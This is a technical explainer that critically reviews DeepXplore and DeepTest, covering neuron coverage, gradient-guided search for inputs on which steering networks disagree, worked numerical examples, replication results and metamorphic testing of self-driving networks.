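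A low score after ten images also doesn't show that a measure is good. Suppose a tester divides the range of steering angles into 1,000 equal slices and counts how many of them the network's outputs fall into. Ten images can reach at most 1% of the slices, so this crude measure would beat code coverage as easily as neuron coverage does, even though it ignores the inside of the network. To show that neuron coverage is worth raising, researchers have to test whether images that raise it also reveal more failures. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, still lists the link between this kind of coverage and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

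### Pairs of handwritten digits

Pei and colleagues also argue that different kinds of input activate different neurons. To test this on the 268-neuron digit network, they chose 100 random pairs of images showing the same digit and 100 pairs showing different digits. For each pair, they counted the active neurons that the two images had in common. The last column of the table follows from the other two, because adding the two images' active neurons counts the shared ones twice.

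| Pair | Active neurons per image | Active for both | Active for at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 | 94.0 |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 | 121.3 |

Two images of the same digit share 88% of their active neurons, compared with 55% for different digits. A pair of different digits therefore covers about 45% of the network, while a pair of the same digit covers about 35%. This is how a measure of variety should behave. (The formula with "for all" would rank them the wrong way round, at 17% and 28%.)

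Even images of different digits activate many of the same neurons. Two such images share almost 46 active neurons, compared with about 26 if each image activated 84 of the 268 neurons at random. Some neurons seem to be active for most digits.

This result is expected, because a network that gives different answers for a 4 and an 8 must respond to them differently somewhere. The experiment doesn't test whether an 8 that the network misreads activates different neurons from an 8 that it reads correctly, which a tester needs to know. If the two activate nearly the same neurons, a search for higher coverage is not especially likely to find the misread one.

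Pei and colleagues ran this experiment only on digits. Steering angles have no classes, but a similar test could use pairs of frames whose recorded angles are close together or far apart. It would need to separate the effect of the angle from that of the scenery, since two frames with similar angles may come from the same stretch of road.

### Does one neuron stand for one rule?

Pei and colleagues describe neuron coverage as an estimate of how many of a network's learned rules a test set exercises. This assumes that each neuron has its own rule. They cite earlier studies suggesting that a neuron tends to pick out a specific feature independently of other neurons. But they warn in a footnote that one can't always match a neuron to a particular object or property, and that the labels in their car-and-face example only illustrate a tendency.

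Neuron coverage can miss a fault that depends on several neurons being active together, as the paper's own example of a hidden fault shows. In it, the toy network mistakes a face for a car when "Nose" and "Red" are both highly active, as they might be for a picture of a clown. Ordinary tests would probably miss this fault because red noses are rare. Neuron coverage would miss it too, because a red car activates "Red" and an ordinary face activates "Nose", so both neurons count as covered although no test has activated them together. For this reason, some of the finer criteria that followed measure combinations of neurons.

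A neuron can also be active but have little effect on the next layer. Its effect on a neuron in that layer is its output multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. An output of 10 with a weight of 0.001 contributes 0.01, while an output of 0.1 with a weight of 2 contributes 0.2. With a threshold of 0.75 on the unscaled outputs, only the first neuron would count as active, even though its effect is smaller.

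An experiment with DAVE-2 gives reason to doubt that an active neuron means a rule is at work. Bojarski and colleagues gave the network a picture of a forest with no road and found that the outputs of its first two convolutional layers were mostly noise, with no useful information for steering. Noise can still raise a filter's average output above the threshold, so a picture like this could increase a test set's neuron coverage without exercising anything the network had learned about roads.

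## Searching for an image that splits the networks

Neuron coverage can score existing images but doesn't produce new ones. Pei and colleagues generate new images by starting from an existing one, called a seed input, which needs no label, and changing it in small steps until the networks disagree. The result is called a difference-inducing input. Each step follows a gradient to increase a formula whose value rises with both disagreement and new neuron activity.

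### The algorithm, step by step

The tester supplies the trained networks, a set of seed images and five settings: two weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, the step size $s$, the activation threshold $t$ and the neuron coverage $p$ at which the program should stop. The program then runs this loop:

1. Take the next seed image $x$, on which all the networks should agree, and note the class $c$ they give it.
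2. Pick one network at random. The search will try to change its answer while the others keep theirs.
3. Calculate the joint objective, a number that rises when the chosen network moves away from the others and when neurons not yet covered respond more strongly.
4. Calculate the gradient of this number with respect to the image.
5. Alter the gradient so that it obeys the domain constraint, for example by allowing only a uniform change of brightness.
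6. Multiply the altered gradient by $s$ and add it to the image.
7. Run the networks on the new image. If the chosen network still agrees with the others, return to step 3.
8. If it disagrees, keep the image and mark the neurons it activates as covered.
9. Stop if coverage has reached $p$. Otherwise go on to the next seed, and after the last seed start again with the first.

Only images on which the networks disagree count towards coverage. If an image halfway through a search activates fifty new neurons but the networks still agree on it, those neurons are not counted.

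Step 1 requires the networks to agree on the seed's class, but the pseudocode doesn't check that they do. It takes the class from the first network, with a comment that the others should give the same one. A user must therefore decide how to handle seeds on which the networks already disagree, since a program that counts them will report disagreements it didn't have to search for.

The inner loop has no step limit, so it would run forever if the networks were identical. The outer loop ends only when coverage reaches $p$, which may never happen if some neurons are very hard to activate. Reusing a seed image can still help, because the program picks the network and the neurons at random and may reach a different image the second time.

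### The joint objective

For a neuron $m$ that no kept image has activated, the objective is

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} F_i(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_m(x)$$

where $F_i(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to class $c$, $j$ is the network picked in step 2, and $f_m(x)$ is the output of neuron $m$.

The sum rises when the other networks assign a higher probability to the seed's original class. Without the sum, the search could change every network's prediction to the same new class and never produce a disagreement. The second term rewards a fall in network $j$'s probability for the original class. A larger $\lambda_1$ gives more weight to lowering that probability relative to keeping the other networks' probabilities high. The last term rewards a stronger response from neuron $m$, and setting $\lambda_2$ to zero removes this term.

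Suppose three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to a picture being a 3, and the search tries to change the third network's answer. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0$, the objective is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1.1. If a changed picture lowers the third probability to 0.2 and leaves the others unchanged, the objective rises to 1.5, against an upper bound of 2.

The formula has a single neuron $m$, while the pseudocode sums the activations of one neuron from each network. Both versions choose neurons again at every step. With hundreds of uncovered neurons to choose from, the search rarely picks the same one twice in a row, so it doesn't consistently increase any particular neuron's activation.

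### From class probabilities to steering angles

Pei and colleagues write this objective for classifiers. A steering network has no class $c$, and the simplest translation puts its angle $y_i(x)$ where the probability was:

$$\text{obj}(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} y_i(x) \;-\; \lambda_1 y_j(x) \;+\; \lambda_2 f_m(x)$$

If positive angles steer right, as in DAVE-2, the search pushes network $j$ to the left and the others to the right. This suits a right-hand bend. On a left-hand bend, where all the angles start negative, the tester should reverse the signs of the angle terms. Otherwise the search pushes network $j$ further left, and no two networks steer in opposite directions until at least one of the others changes from a negative angle to a positive one.

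The translation also changes how the search behaves because angles, unlike probabilities, are not capped. If brightening an image turns three networks to the right by the same amount, $\delta$, then with $\lambda_1 = 1$ the objective rises by $\delta + \delta - \delta = \delta$. The search therefore keeps brightening the image even though the differences between the networks' angles stay the same. If network 3 is the chosen one, setting $\lambda_1 = 2$ makes the angle terms $(y_1 - y_3) + (y_2 - y_3)$, so a movement that all three share cancels out. For $n$ networks, the value of $\lambda_1$ that cancels shared movement is $n - 1$.

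In a classifier, highly confident networks have little influence on the direction of the search. For a standard two-class network, the slope of the probability $p$ with respect to the score behind it is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.24 at $p = 0.6$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Confident networks therefore start to constrain the search only when their confidence drops. Steering angles don't flatten out in this way, so the other networks influence the search from the first step.

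A tester could also replace steering angles with classes, as Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues did in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* for some of their attacks. The original objective then needs no change, but this works only for networks that output class probabilities, and DAVE-2 does not. *DeepBillboard* (2020) targets steering directly instead of comparing class probabilities. It generates a printable roadside billboard, and its objective rewards a likely, large and lasting effect on steering.

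### An illustrative search

The following numbers are made up. Three networks, A, B and C, receive a picture of a gentle right-hand bend, and the only allowed change is to add the same amount $b$ to every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative $b$ darkens the picture. The angles in radians, with positive angles to the right, are

$$A = 0.10 + 0.2b, \qquad B = 0.08 + 0.1b, \qquad C = 0.06 + 0.9b$$

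The program picks C as the network to push away, sets $\lambda_1 = 1$, and leaves out the coverage term. The slope of the objective with respect to $b$ is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.6, so darkening the picture raises the objective. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers $b$ by 0.06.

| Steps taken | $b$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.088 | 0.074 | 0.006 |
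| 2 | −0.12 | 0.076 | 0.068 | −0.048 |

After two steps, C steers left while A and B still steer right. If the tester counts opposite directions as a disagreement, the search ends there. If the tester instead requires a margin of 0.2 radians, the search would need two more steps.

Whether the search succeeds depends on which network the program randomly picks. If it picks A, the slope is 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.8, and if it picks B, the slope is 1.0. In both cases the search brightens the picture, and all three angles rise together and never point in opposite directions. Only one of the three possible picks therefore finds the disagreement in the table.

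The weight $\lambda_1$ can also reverse the search. With C as the chosen network, the slope is $0.3 - 0.9\lambda_1$. At $\lambda_1 = 2$, one step is enough. If $\lambda_1$ is below one third, the search brightens the picture, because turning A and B further right then raises the formula's value more than turning C left does.

### When coverage pulls the other way

Now add an uncovered neuron with output $0.1 + 0.5b$ and an activation threshold of 0.2. With C as the chosen network and $\lambda_1 = 1$, the slope of the whole objective becomes

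$$-0.6 + 0.5\lambda_2$$

At $\lambda_2 = 0.1$, the slope is −0.55 and the search still succeeds in two steps. At $\lambda_2 = 1.5$, the slope is +0.15, so the picture gets brighter by 0.015 per step. The slope changes sign at $\lambda_2 = 1.2$, where the two aims cancel and the picture doesn't change.

With $\lambda_2 = 1.5$, the neuron passes its threshold on the fourteenth step. All three networks still steer right, so the program never records the activation under the opposite-directions rule. With a margin of 0.2 radians, the same search ends in a disagreement after 19 steps, and C now steers too far right instead of left. The coverage term has then led the search to a different failure of the same network, as its designers intended.

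The example uses a threshold above zero because a threshold of 0, which Pei and colleagues used for their main steering results, can prevent the coverage term from activating new neurons. If the program reads neurons after the ReLU, a neuron that is inactive at that threshold outputs exactly 0 and has a gradient of 0, so $\lambda_2$ multiplies 0. The coverage term can then strengthen only neurons that the current image already activates. Other neurons can become active only through changes made for other reasons.

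Pei and colleagues compared $\lambda_2 = 1$ with $\lambda_2 = 0$ on digit networks, with a threshold of 0.25 and 2,000 seeds in each of three runs. To measure diversity, they summed the absolute pixel changes between each generated image and its seed, then averaged the sums across images.

| Run | Diversity, without and with coverage | Neuron coverage, without and with | Disagreements, without and with |
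|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 237.9 → 283.3 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 194.6 → 253.2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 170.8 → 182.7 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 |

The coverage term raised this measure by 7 to 30% and reduced the number of disagreements by 10 to 14%. Pei and colleagues consider this worthwhile, because many near-copies with one underlying cause are worth little. But the distance from a seed is a poor measure of variety. Ten seeds all darkened by the same large amount score higher than ten changed in different but smaller ways. The three runs without coverage also differ from each other by up to 67 points, more than the coverage term added in any run.

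### Three constraints on the image

An unconstrained gradient step changes each pixel separately, and the result usually looks like faint noise. The domain constraint limits the search to changes that a camera could plausibly record. Pei and colleagues first considered Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of adding constraints to an optimisation problem, but found that most of their constraints did not fit that method. They instead use simple rules to alter the gradient before each step.

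Under the uniform lighting constraint, the program raises all pixel values by the same amount if the average entry of the gradient is positive, and otherwise lowers them all by that amount. This makes the search much harder. In the earlier adversarial example, moving each of 921,600 pixel values by 0.01 in its own best direction shifted the angle by about 0.9 radians. If the gradient entries all have the same size and their signs are random, moving every value by 0.01 in the same direction shifts the angle by only about 0.001 radians, because the effects nearly cancel. A network that swerves when the picture gets slightly darker is therefore sensitive to overall brightness.

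Under this rule, the change is always one step, however steep the slope. In the illustrative search, $b$ would fall by 0.1 instead of 0.06, and C would cross to the left on the first step. Every value of $\lambda_2$ below 1.2 would give the same search, so the weights only matter when they reverse its direction.

The program applies the gradient only inside a single small rectangle of the image. The rectangle simulates something covering part of the lens, either by accident or through an attack. Each pixel inside it changes according to its own gradient entry, so the rectangle fills with whatever pattern helps to split the networks, which need not look like a leaf or a piece of tape. A rectangle of 20 by 20 pixels in a colour image gives the search 1,200 values to adjust, compared with one for uniform lighting.

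**Many small dark patches.** At each step, the program picks a tiny patch at a random position. If the average gradient in the patch is positive, the program sets the gradient there to zero, so the patch doesn't change. Otherwise it applies the gradient, and over many steps dark patches build up like dirt on the lens. The paper's rule doesn't guarantee that every pixel gets darker. For example, gradient entries of −5, −1 and 2 have a negative average, but the third pixel would get brighter unless the program changed all the pixels in the patch together.

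The rectangle and the dark patches appear in the paper's sample images. Pei and colleagues changed only the lighting in all their other image experiments. Their run times and totals of more than 1,700 disagreements per steering network therefore come from a search that could only brighten or darken images.

### How long a search takes

On a laptop with a graphics card, the program took about half a second to find the first disagreement between the steering networks. Pei and colleagues varied one setting at a time.

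| Setting | Values tried | Seconds to the first steering disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $s$ | 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 | 0.51, 0.50, 0.53, 0.55, 0.54 |
| $\lambda_1$ | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 0.62, 0.59, 0.57, 0.58 |
| $\lambda_2$ | 0.5, 1, 2, 3 | 0.56, 0.61, 0.67, 0.74 |

The usual settings for steering were $s = 10$, $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.1$. If each test varied one setting and kept the others at these values, the 0.55 in the first row and the 0.59 in the second come from identical settings, and the gap of 0.04 seconds is noise. That gap is nearly as large as any difference within those two rows. Only $\lambda_2$ has a clear effect. Raising it from the smallest value to the largest increases the time by about a third. A heavier coverage weight probably sends the search the wrong way more often, as in the illustrative example.

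Pei and colleagues conclude that 0.5 tends to be the best value of $\lambda_2$ for all their datasets. But 0.5 was the smallest value they timed, so 0.1 or 0 could well be faster. Speed is also a doubtful basis for choosing this weight, since the weight is meant to make the search look for more than the nearest disagreement.

Strangely, making the step ten thousand times larger barely changed the search time for the steering networks (first row). In theory, Pei and colleagues explain, a small step needs more repetitions and a large one may overshoot and oscillate around the best point. The networks for general photographs behaved that way, taking 9.3 seconds at a step size of 0.01, 1.06 seconds at 10 and 6.66 seconds at 100. For steering, either most of the half second went to fixed overhead such as preparing the gradient calculation, or the networks were so close to disagreeing on many seeds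 that almost any change was enough.

The program reached full coverage of the convolutional filters with 12 seeds in 9.8 to 12.3 seconds, depending on the steering network. Training a large image classifier can take a week on one graphics card, so once a developer has several trained networks, the search adds very little computing time.

### Nearly identical networks

The earlier comparison of a digit network with slightly altered copies of itself also shows how quickly the search slows as networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues trained the original for ten rounds and changed one thing in each copy. The table gives the average number of steps to the first disagreement over 100 seeds. The program stopped after 1,000 steps if it had found none.

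| What differed | Size of the difference and average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Training images | 1: none found; 100: 616; 1,000: 504; 10,000: 257 |
| Filters in each convolutional layer | 1: 70; 2: 54; 3: 33; 4: 19 |
| Rounds of training | 5: 454; 10: 434; 20: 349; 40: 210 |

The search also ran out of time on pairs of identical networks, because a network can't disagree with an exact copy of itself.

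The search split the networks faster when they differed by one filter per layer than when they differed by 10,000 training images. This may be partly because a network with more filters has more weights, so it can't start training from the same random values as the original, whereas the other variants can. The three steering networks differ in similar ways. Pei and colleagues gave DAVE-norminit differently scaled starting weights from DAVE-orig, and DAVE-dropout has fewer layers, so it is not surprising that the three disagree quickly.

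The longest searches are hard to reconcile with the lighting rule. If a step size of 10 means 10 out of 255, about 25 steps in one direction turn any picture completely black or white. A search that lasted hundreds of steps must have alternated between brightening and darkening the picture, or the program must have scaled its steps differently for the digits.

A time-out means only that the search found no disagreement near those seeds along the paths it followed, so the two networks may still disagree elsewhere.

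### Disagreements that the gradient misses

As the image moves away from the seed, ReLU neurons switch on or off and the slope can change completely, which can mislead a search. Suppose A and B are the same as in the illustrative example, but C stays at 0.06 until the picture is darker by 0.3 and then turns left by 0.9 radians for each further unit of darkness. At $b = -0.4$ the networks disagree, with A at 0.02, B at 0.04 and C at −0.03.

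With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and no coverage term, plain gradient steps don't find this disagreement whichever network the program picks:

- If it picks C, the starting slope is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. C itself contributes nothing, and the search brightens the picture.
- If it picks B, the slope is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the search brightens the picture again.
- If it picks A, the slope is 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, and the search darkens the picture by 0.01 a step. Once $b$ falls below −0.3, C starts to turn left, the slope jumps to 0.1 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the next step pushes the picture back towards the light.

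In the last case, the search stays near a local optimum, a point better than its immediate surroundings but not the best overall. A larger step might move past it, but might also skip a narrow range of brightness in which the networks disagree. More seeds help if some are already dark, which is unlikely when all the recordings come from daytime drives.

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their search can't guarantee the absence of errors. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017), the same four researchers instead tried every possible version of an image, for kinds of change that produce few enough versions to test. Uniform brightness is one such change, because a seed with whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255 has at most 510 brighter or darker versions. A tester can run all of them without calculating a gradient.

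The exhaustive search found up to 64.8 times more brightness violations than a gradient-based method. The comparison covers computer vision systems, and the ratio may differ for steering networks. The ratio also overstates the gap in distinct faults if neighbouring brightness levels of one picture count as separate violations. Even so, the gradient-based method did poorly on brightness changes, which DeepXplore used for most of its image experiments.

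When each pixel can change separately, there are too many possible images to try them all. A patch of 10 by 10 greyscale pixels can be filled in more than $10^{240}$ ways, and following a gradient is far better than guessing. Pei and colleagues note, however, that a suitable gradient is difficult to calculate for rain or snow.

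## What DeepXplore found in three steering networks

Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on fifteen networks, three for each of five tasks: steering, reading digits, classifying photographs, and detecting malicious PDF files and Android apps. They report thousands of errors in total, but several of their experiments used only the digit networks.

| Experiment | Measured on steering networks? |
|---|---|
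| Disagreements found from 2,000 seeds | yes |
| Time to the first disagreement and to "100% coverage" | yes |
| Coverage compared with random and adversarial images | yes, but the headline figures average over tasks |
| Variety of images with and without the coverage term | no, digits only |
| Search between nearly identical networks | no, digits only |
| Retraining on generated images | no, digits only |
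| Finding mislabelled training data | no, digits only |

### Three versions of DAVE-2

DAVE-orig follows Nvidia's design but includes the layer of 1,164 neurons that Nvidia's own network probably lacked. DAVE-norminit has different starting weights and lacks the first batch normalization layer, which rescales values to a common mean and spread. DAVE-dropout has fewer layers overall but adds two dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training so the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them.

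The reported accuracies are one minus the mean squared error, so they depend on the unit of the angle. If the angles are in radians, DAVE-orig has a mean squared error of 0.0009. In degrees, the same errors would give a mean squared error of 2.95 and an accuracy of −195%.

A fairer score would measure how much lower each network's error is than that of a network that always predicts an angle of zero. If always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of about 0.04, as estimated earlier, the three networks' errors are 97.8%, 98.5% and 99% lower. The copy of DAVE-2 that Valiente and colleagues built would score 99% on Pei and colleagues' scale but only 76% on this one.

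The networks' root mean squared errors of 0.02 to 0.03 look surprisingly good. The winner of Udacity's competition had errors of 0.0483 on the public test data and 0.0512 on the private test data, according to *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022), and the best copy of DAVE-2 that Du and colleagues trained had an error of 0.09 on held-out images. Tian and colleagues, in *DeepTest* (2017), describe Udacity's angles as scaled so that 1 means 25 degrees. Pei and colleagues give no unit beside their figures, so theirs may differ, and it is unclear whether their networks steered better than the competition's winner.

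### Disagreements from 2,000 frames

Pei and colleagues randomly chose 2,000 test frames as seeds and let the program change only their brightness. They report 1,720 difference-inducing inputs for DAVE-orig (86% of the seeds), 1,866 for DAVE-norminit (93%) and 1,930 for DAVE-dropout (97%). The program seems to have kept at most one image per seed, because none of the fifteen networks has more than 2,000 and the three Android networks have exactly 2,000 each.

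These percentages measure how often a search that adjusts the lighting makes the networks disagree, not how often the networks steer wrongly on ordinary roads.

The seeds are also less varied than one might expect from their number. If the 5,614 test frames come from one camera at 20 frames a second, they cover less than five minutes of driving. Choosing 2,000 of them at random then gives one frame every 0.14 seconds on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. A shaded stretch of road that lasts ten seconds would supply about 70 seeds, and one weakness in shade could produce 70 disagreements. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) lists only sunny weather among the conditions in Udacity's test data.

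Pei and colleagues call the disagreements erroneous behaviours, but they report no human check of the images, so the share of real errors is unknown. Some of the images may show a road where both angles are safe, and others may be too dark or too bright for anyone to steer by. Checking a random sample of 100 of the 5,516 steering disagreements would not have taken long. If 90 of those had been clear errors, the share of real errors among all the disagreements would probably lie between about 83% and 95%.

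An early reader raised this problem in Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems*, a 2017 blog post published before the conference version. The reader points out that driving often has no single right answer and expects "a long, manual process" of sorting disagreements. In replies included in the post, Pei and colleagues mention a trial that started from random images instead of real ones. The program still found disagreements, but the results didn't look like real pictures. Because disagreements are easy to produce even where they have no bearing on driving, a high count is worth little unless the images are realistic.

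### The guardrail picture

DeepXplore's best-known result is a pair of pictures of the same road, the second slightly darker than the first. The network correctly steers left on the first picture but steers right, towards the guardrail, on the second. Since the road is the same, a person can tell that the second answer is wrong without comparing it with another network's.

Pei and colleagues inferred that the car "crashes into the guardrail" from one steering output, without driving a car on a road or in a simulator. A car receives a new picture many times a second, and the output for one picture isn't enough to tell whether the car would correct itself on the next or keep turning right. In their replies to Foretellix, they agreed that a real self-driving car would have a wrapper around the network to handle the network's bad decisions, and that testers should test the wrapper too.

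The example shows that at least one of the networks makes such an error. It is weak evidence of how common the error is, because Pei and colleagues chose the picture for display. The paper shows nine other driving pairs, three for each kind of change to the image, so readers can inspect at most four examples of the lighting change that produced the 5,516 counted disagreements.

### A second run of the same program

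An independent test gave much lower success rates for lighting. In *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique*, Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020) ran the released DeepXplore code unchanged and recorded the share of seeds for which it found a disagreement. They were comparing it with their own tool, DAEGEN, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their results for the steering networks also cover the single rectangle and the dark patches, for which Pei and colleagues gave no counts.

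| Network | Lighting, original | Lighting, second run | One rectangle, second run | Dark patches, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-orig | 86.0% | 21.2% | 100% | 0.5% |
| DAVE-norminit | 93.3% | 43.5% | 78.2% | 11.5% |
| DAVE-dropout | 96.5% | 45.1% | 100% | 9.1% |
| Average | 91.9% | 36.6% | 92.7% | 7.0% |

For lighting, the networks rank in the same order in both runs, with DAVE-orig the hardest to make disagree with the others, but the average falls from 92% in the original to 37% in the second run. A general mistake in running the program probably didn't cause the drop, because the second run did better than the original on digits (73% of seeds compared with 64%). Different settings could explain it. Matos Júnior and colleagues followed the program's instructions but don't list the step size, the weights or any limit on the number of steps. Until someone repeats the test and records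 those settings, it is better to treat 92% as the result of one configuration than as a property of the networks.

The type of change allowed matters even more. On DAVE-orig, the program succeeded on every seed when it could fill a rectangle with any pattern, but on only one seed in 200 when it could only add dark patches. This difference is consistent with how many values the search can adjust under each constraint and how freely it can adjust them. A tester can therefore make the same network look fragile or robust by choosing the constraint.

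The second run also shows roughly how much the program changes brightness. On digits, the average distance between a generated image and its seed was 14.03, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. A digit image has 784 pixels, and $\sqrt{784} = 28$, so this is equivalent to changing every pixel by about half the full brightness range. For steering, the average was 90. If the steering images were in colour and used the same scale, the equivalent change was about 45% of the range for images of 200 by 66 pixels, or about 9% for images of 640 by 480. A 45% change would be much more than a slight darkening, and might have turned much of the road black or white.

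Although DAEGEN reads only the networks' outputs, it found a disagreement on every steering seed in an average of 4.9 seconds, compared with 8.7 to 11 seconds for DeepXplore. Gradients may still be useful, because DAEGEN can set any single pixel to any value, which is much easier than having to change all the pixels together. Its images also contain noise that a camera is unlikely to produce.

### Coverage against random and adversarial images

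Pei and colleagues also compared the neuron coverage of three sets of images, each 1% of the size of the test set (about 56 images for steering). One set came from DeepXplore, one consisted of adversarial examples, and one was picked at random from the test set. DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons than the random images and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. These are averages over the tasks, and the text has no separate number for steering.

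It is also unclear whether the figures are relative increases or percentage points. Pei and colleagues report elsewhere that adversarial images cover 52.3% of a system's logic. If that is the baseline, 33.2% more could mean coverage of 69.7% or 85.5%.

The coverage term in the objective may explain only a small part of this lead. When Pei and colleagues switched it on in the digit experiment, coverage rose by just 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points, even with ten times the weight they normally used for steering. Most of the extra neurons may instead become active because the program changes the images strongly until the networks disagree. (The digit experiment used many more seeds, which leaves less room for improvement, so the term could matter more for a set of 56 images.)

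The "100% coverage" that the program reached with 12 steering seeds counts only the convolutional filters, which make up 15% of the neurons in DAVE-orig and DAVE-norminit. Once those seeds have covered every filter, that part of the score stays the same whether the next picture shows a new kind of road or the same one again.

### Does a larger pixel change mean a different fault?

The coverage term produced larger pixel changes on digit images, and Pei and colleagues took this as a sign of more varied errors. But the program could change only the brightness in that experiment, so every pixel changed by the same amount unless it reached black or white.

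The distance from the seed is therefore little more than the size of that one change. In the first run, it averaged 237.9 without the coverage term and 283.3 with it. Dividing these averages by the 784 pixels shows that the increase in diversity DeepXplore reports is a larger shift in brightness, from about 30% of the 0-to-1 range to about 36%.

A larger shift might reveal a new fault or the same fault that a smaller shift would have revealed. Suppose a network misreads every digit once the digit's brightness rises by 0.3. A search that stops at 0.3 and one that overshoots to 0.36 have found the same weakness, although the second scores 20% higher.

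To count faults, a tester has to group failures by cause. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), a large study that included driving networks, treats every wrongly predicted input as an error without checking which inputs trigger the same bug. The paper notes that all existing evaluations of coverage share this weakness, because separating the bugs takes a lot of manual work. An easy first step for digit recognition would be to count the different kinds of mistake, such as a 4 read as a 9. For steering, a tester could count the separate stretches of road on which the networks disagree. Neither count would identify causes, but both would keep testers from counting many similar failures, such as those in neighbouring frames, as separate faults.

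### Retraining and mislabelled digits

A developer would most like to know whether the generated images help to repair a network. DeepXplore reports evidence of this only for digit networks, where retraining on its images did 1 to 3% better than retraining on random or adversarial images.

This gain is hard to reconcile with the accuracies of 98.33% to 98.96% they list for the same three designs. Networks that start there can gain at most 1.67 percentage points on the ordinary test set. For a lead of 3 points, the other methods would have to make the networks worse, or the networks would have to start from a lower accuracy. They don't specify which images they used to measure accuracy in this experiment. They did not retrain any steering network.

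In another digit experiment, they used disagreements to find polluted training data, or deliberately mislabelled examples. They trained one network on the ordinary 60,000 digits and another on a copy in which 30% of the 9s were labelled 1. DeepXplore then generated images that the first network classified as a 9 and the second as a 1. They searched the training set for the images most similar to these, using a measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and marked the matches as polluted. This found 95.6% of the mislabelled images.

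DeepXplore doesn't report how many correctly labelled images the method also marked. That matters because marking every image labelled 1 would find all the polluted ones, along with thousands of genuine 1s. The tester also needs a network trained on clean data and has to know which two digits to look at. In this setup, the tester could find every change by comparing the labels in the clean and polluted copies of the dataset. The method would be more useful if the clean network came from a different, trusted dataset, but Pei and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't try the method on steering data, where the equivalent might be a set of frames with left and right angles swapped.

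### Pei and colleagues' own assessment in 2019

Two years later, Pei and colleagues published a shorter version in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*. It repeats the steering counts, the guardrail example and the average gains in coverage, and adds no new driving results. The introduction mentions retraining and polluted data, but the article omits those experiments and the ones on diversity and search time, and refers readers to the original paper for details.

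Its section on limitations is more cautious than the original's. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their changes to images don't capture all the distortions in real-world camera images, and that simulating shadows cast by other objects remains an open problem. They don't return there to the mistakes that all the networks share, or discuss how many of the steering disagreements were real errors.

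## Testing one network by changing the image

A tester with only one steering network can run it on an image and on a copy changed in a way that shouldn't affect the steering, for example by adding light rain. If the correct angle is the same for both and the network outputs very different angles, at least one of its outputs is wrong.

Comparing one network's outputs on the original and changed images removes the need for other networks, but it misses errors that the network makes equally on both. A network that always outputs a steering angle of zero would pass every such test, even though it could not steer around a bend.

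### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a rule on how the output should or should not change when the input changes in a known way. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, give the general form

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i)) \quad \text{for every input } i$$

where $p$ is the program, $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ is the matching change to the output. For a program that calculates sines, one such relation is $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. A tester can run the program on 0.3 and −0.3 and check that the results are opposite without knowing the sine of either number.

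When the weather in the image changes, $f_O$ leaves the steering angle unchanged. Mirroring the image should reverse the sign of the angle, but the mirrored car is then driving on the wrong side of the road. Relations for steering tend to have exceptions like this, whereas the relation for sines has none.

### Nine ways to change a picture

DeepTest, by Tian and colleagues, changes images in nine ways. Adding a constant to every pixel value changes the brightness, and multiplying every value by a constant changes the contrast. The four geometric changes are shifting, enlarging, shearing and rotating the image. The last three are blur, fog and rain. DeepTest makes the fog and rain by combining Photoshop filters.

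The geometric changes are the most doubtful. Tian and colleagues assume that a small geometric change leaves the correct steering angle almost the same, but Nvidia's engineers changed the steering command when they shifted or rotated DAVE-2's training pictures. Tian and colleagues tried shifts of 10 to 100 pixels in each direction and rotations of 3 to 30 degrees. A shift of 100 pixels is nearly a sixth of the width of a Udacity image, so it could easily require a different angle.

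Tian and colleagues tested three networks from the Udacity competition. Rambo, which came second, combines three convolutional networks and uses the differences between consecutive frames. Chauffeur, which came third, passes the features of the last 100 frames to a recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next. Epoch, which came sixth, is a single convolutional network. They trained it themselves because no trained version was public.

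### A search without gradients

Tian and colleagues combine changes to activate more neurons. Unlike DeepXplore, their search doesn't calculate a gradient. It tries random changes and keeps those that work:

1. Take the newest image from a stack that at first holds only the seeds.
2. Pick two changes with random settings. If a change has recently raised neuron coverage, use it again as the first of the two.
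3. Apply both changes to the image.
4. If the result raises coverage, keep it, add it to the stack and save both changes for reuse.
5. Otherwise, try again. After a set number of failures, move on to the next image.

The search is greedy because it accepts any immediate gain in coverage and never gives up a gain to reach a larger one later.

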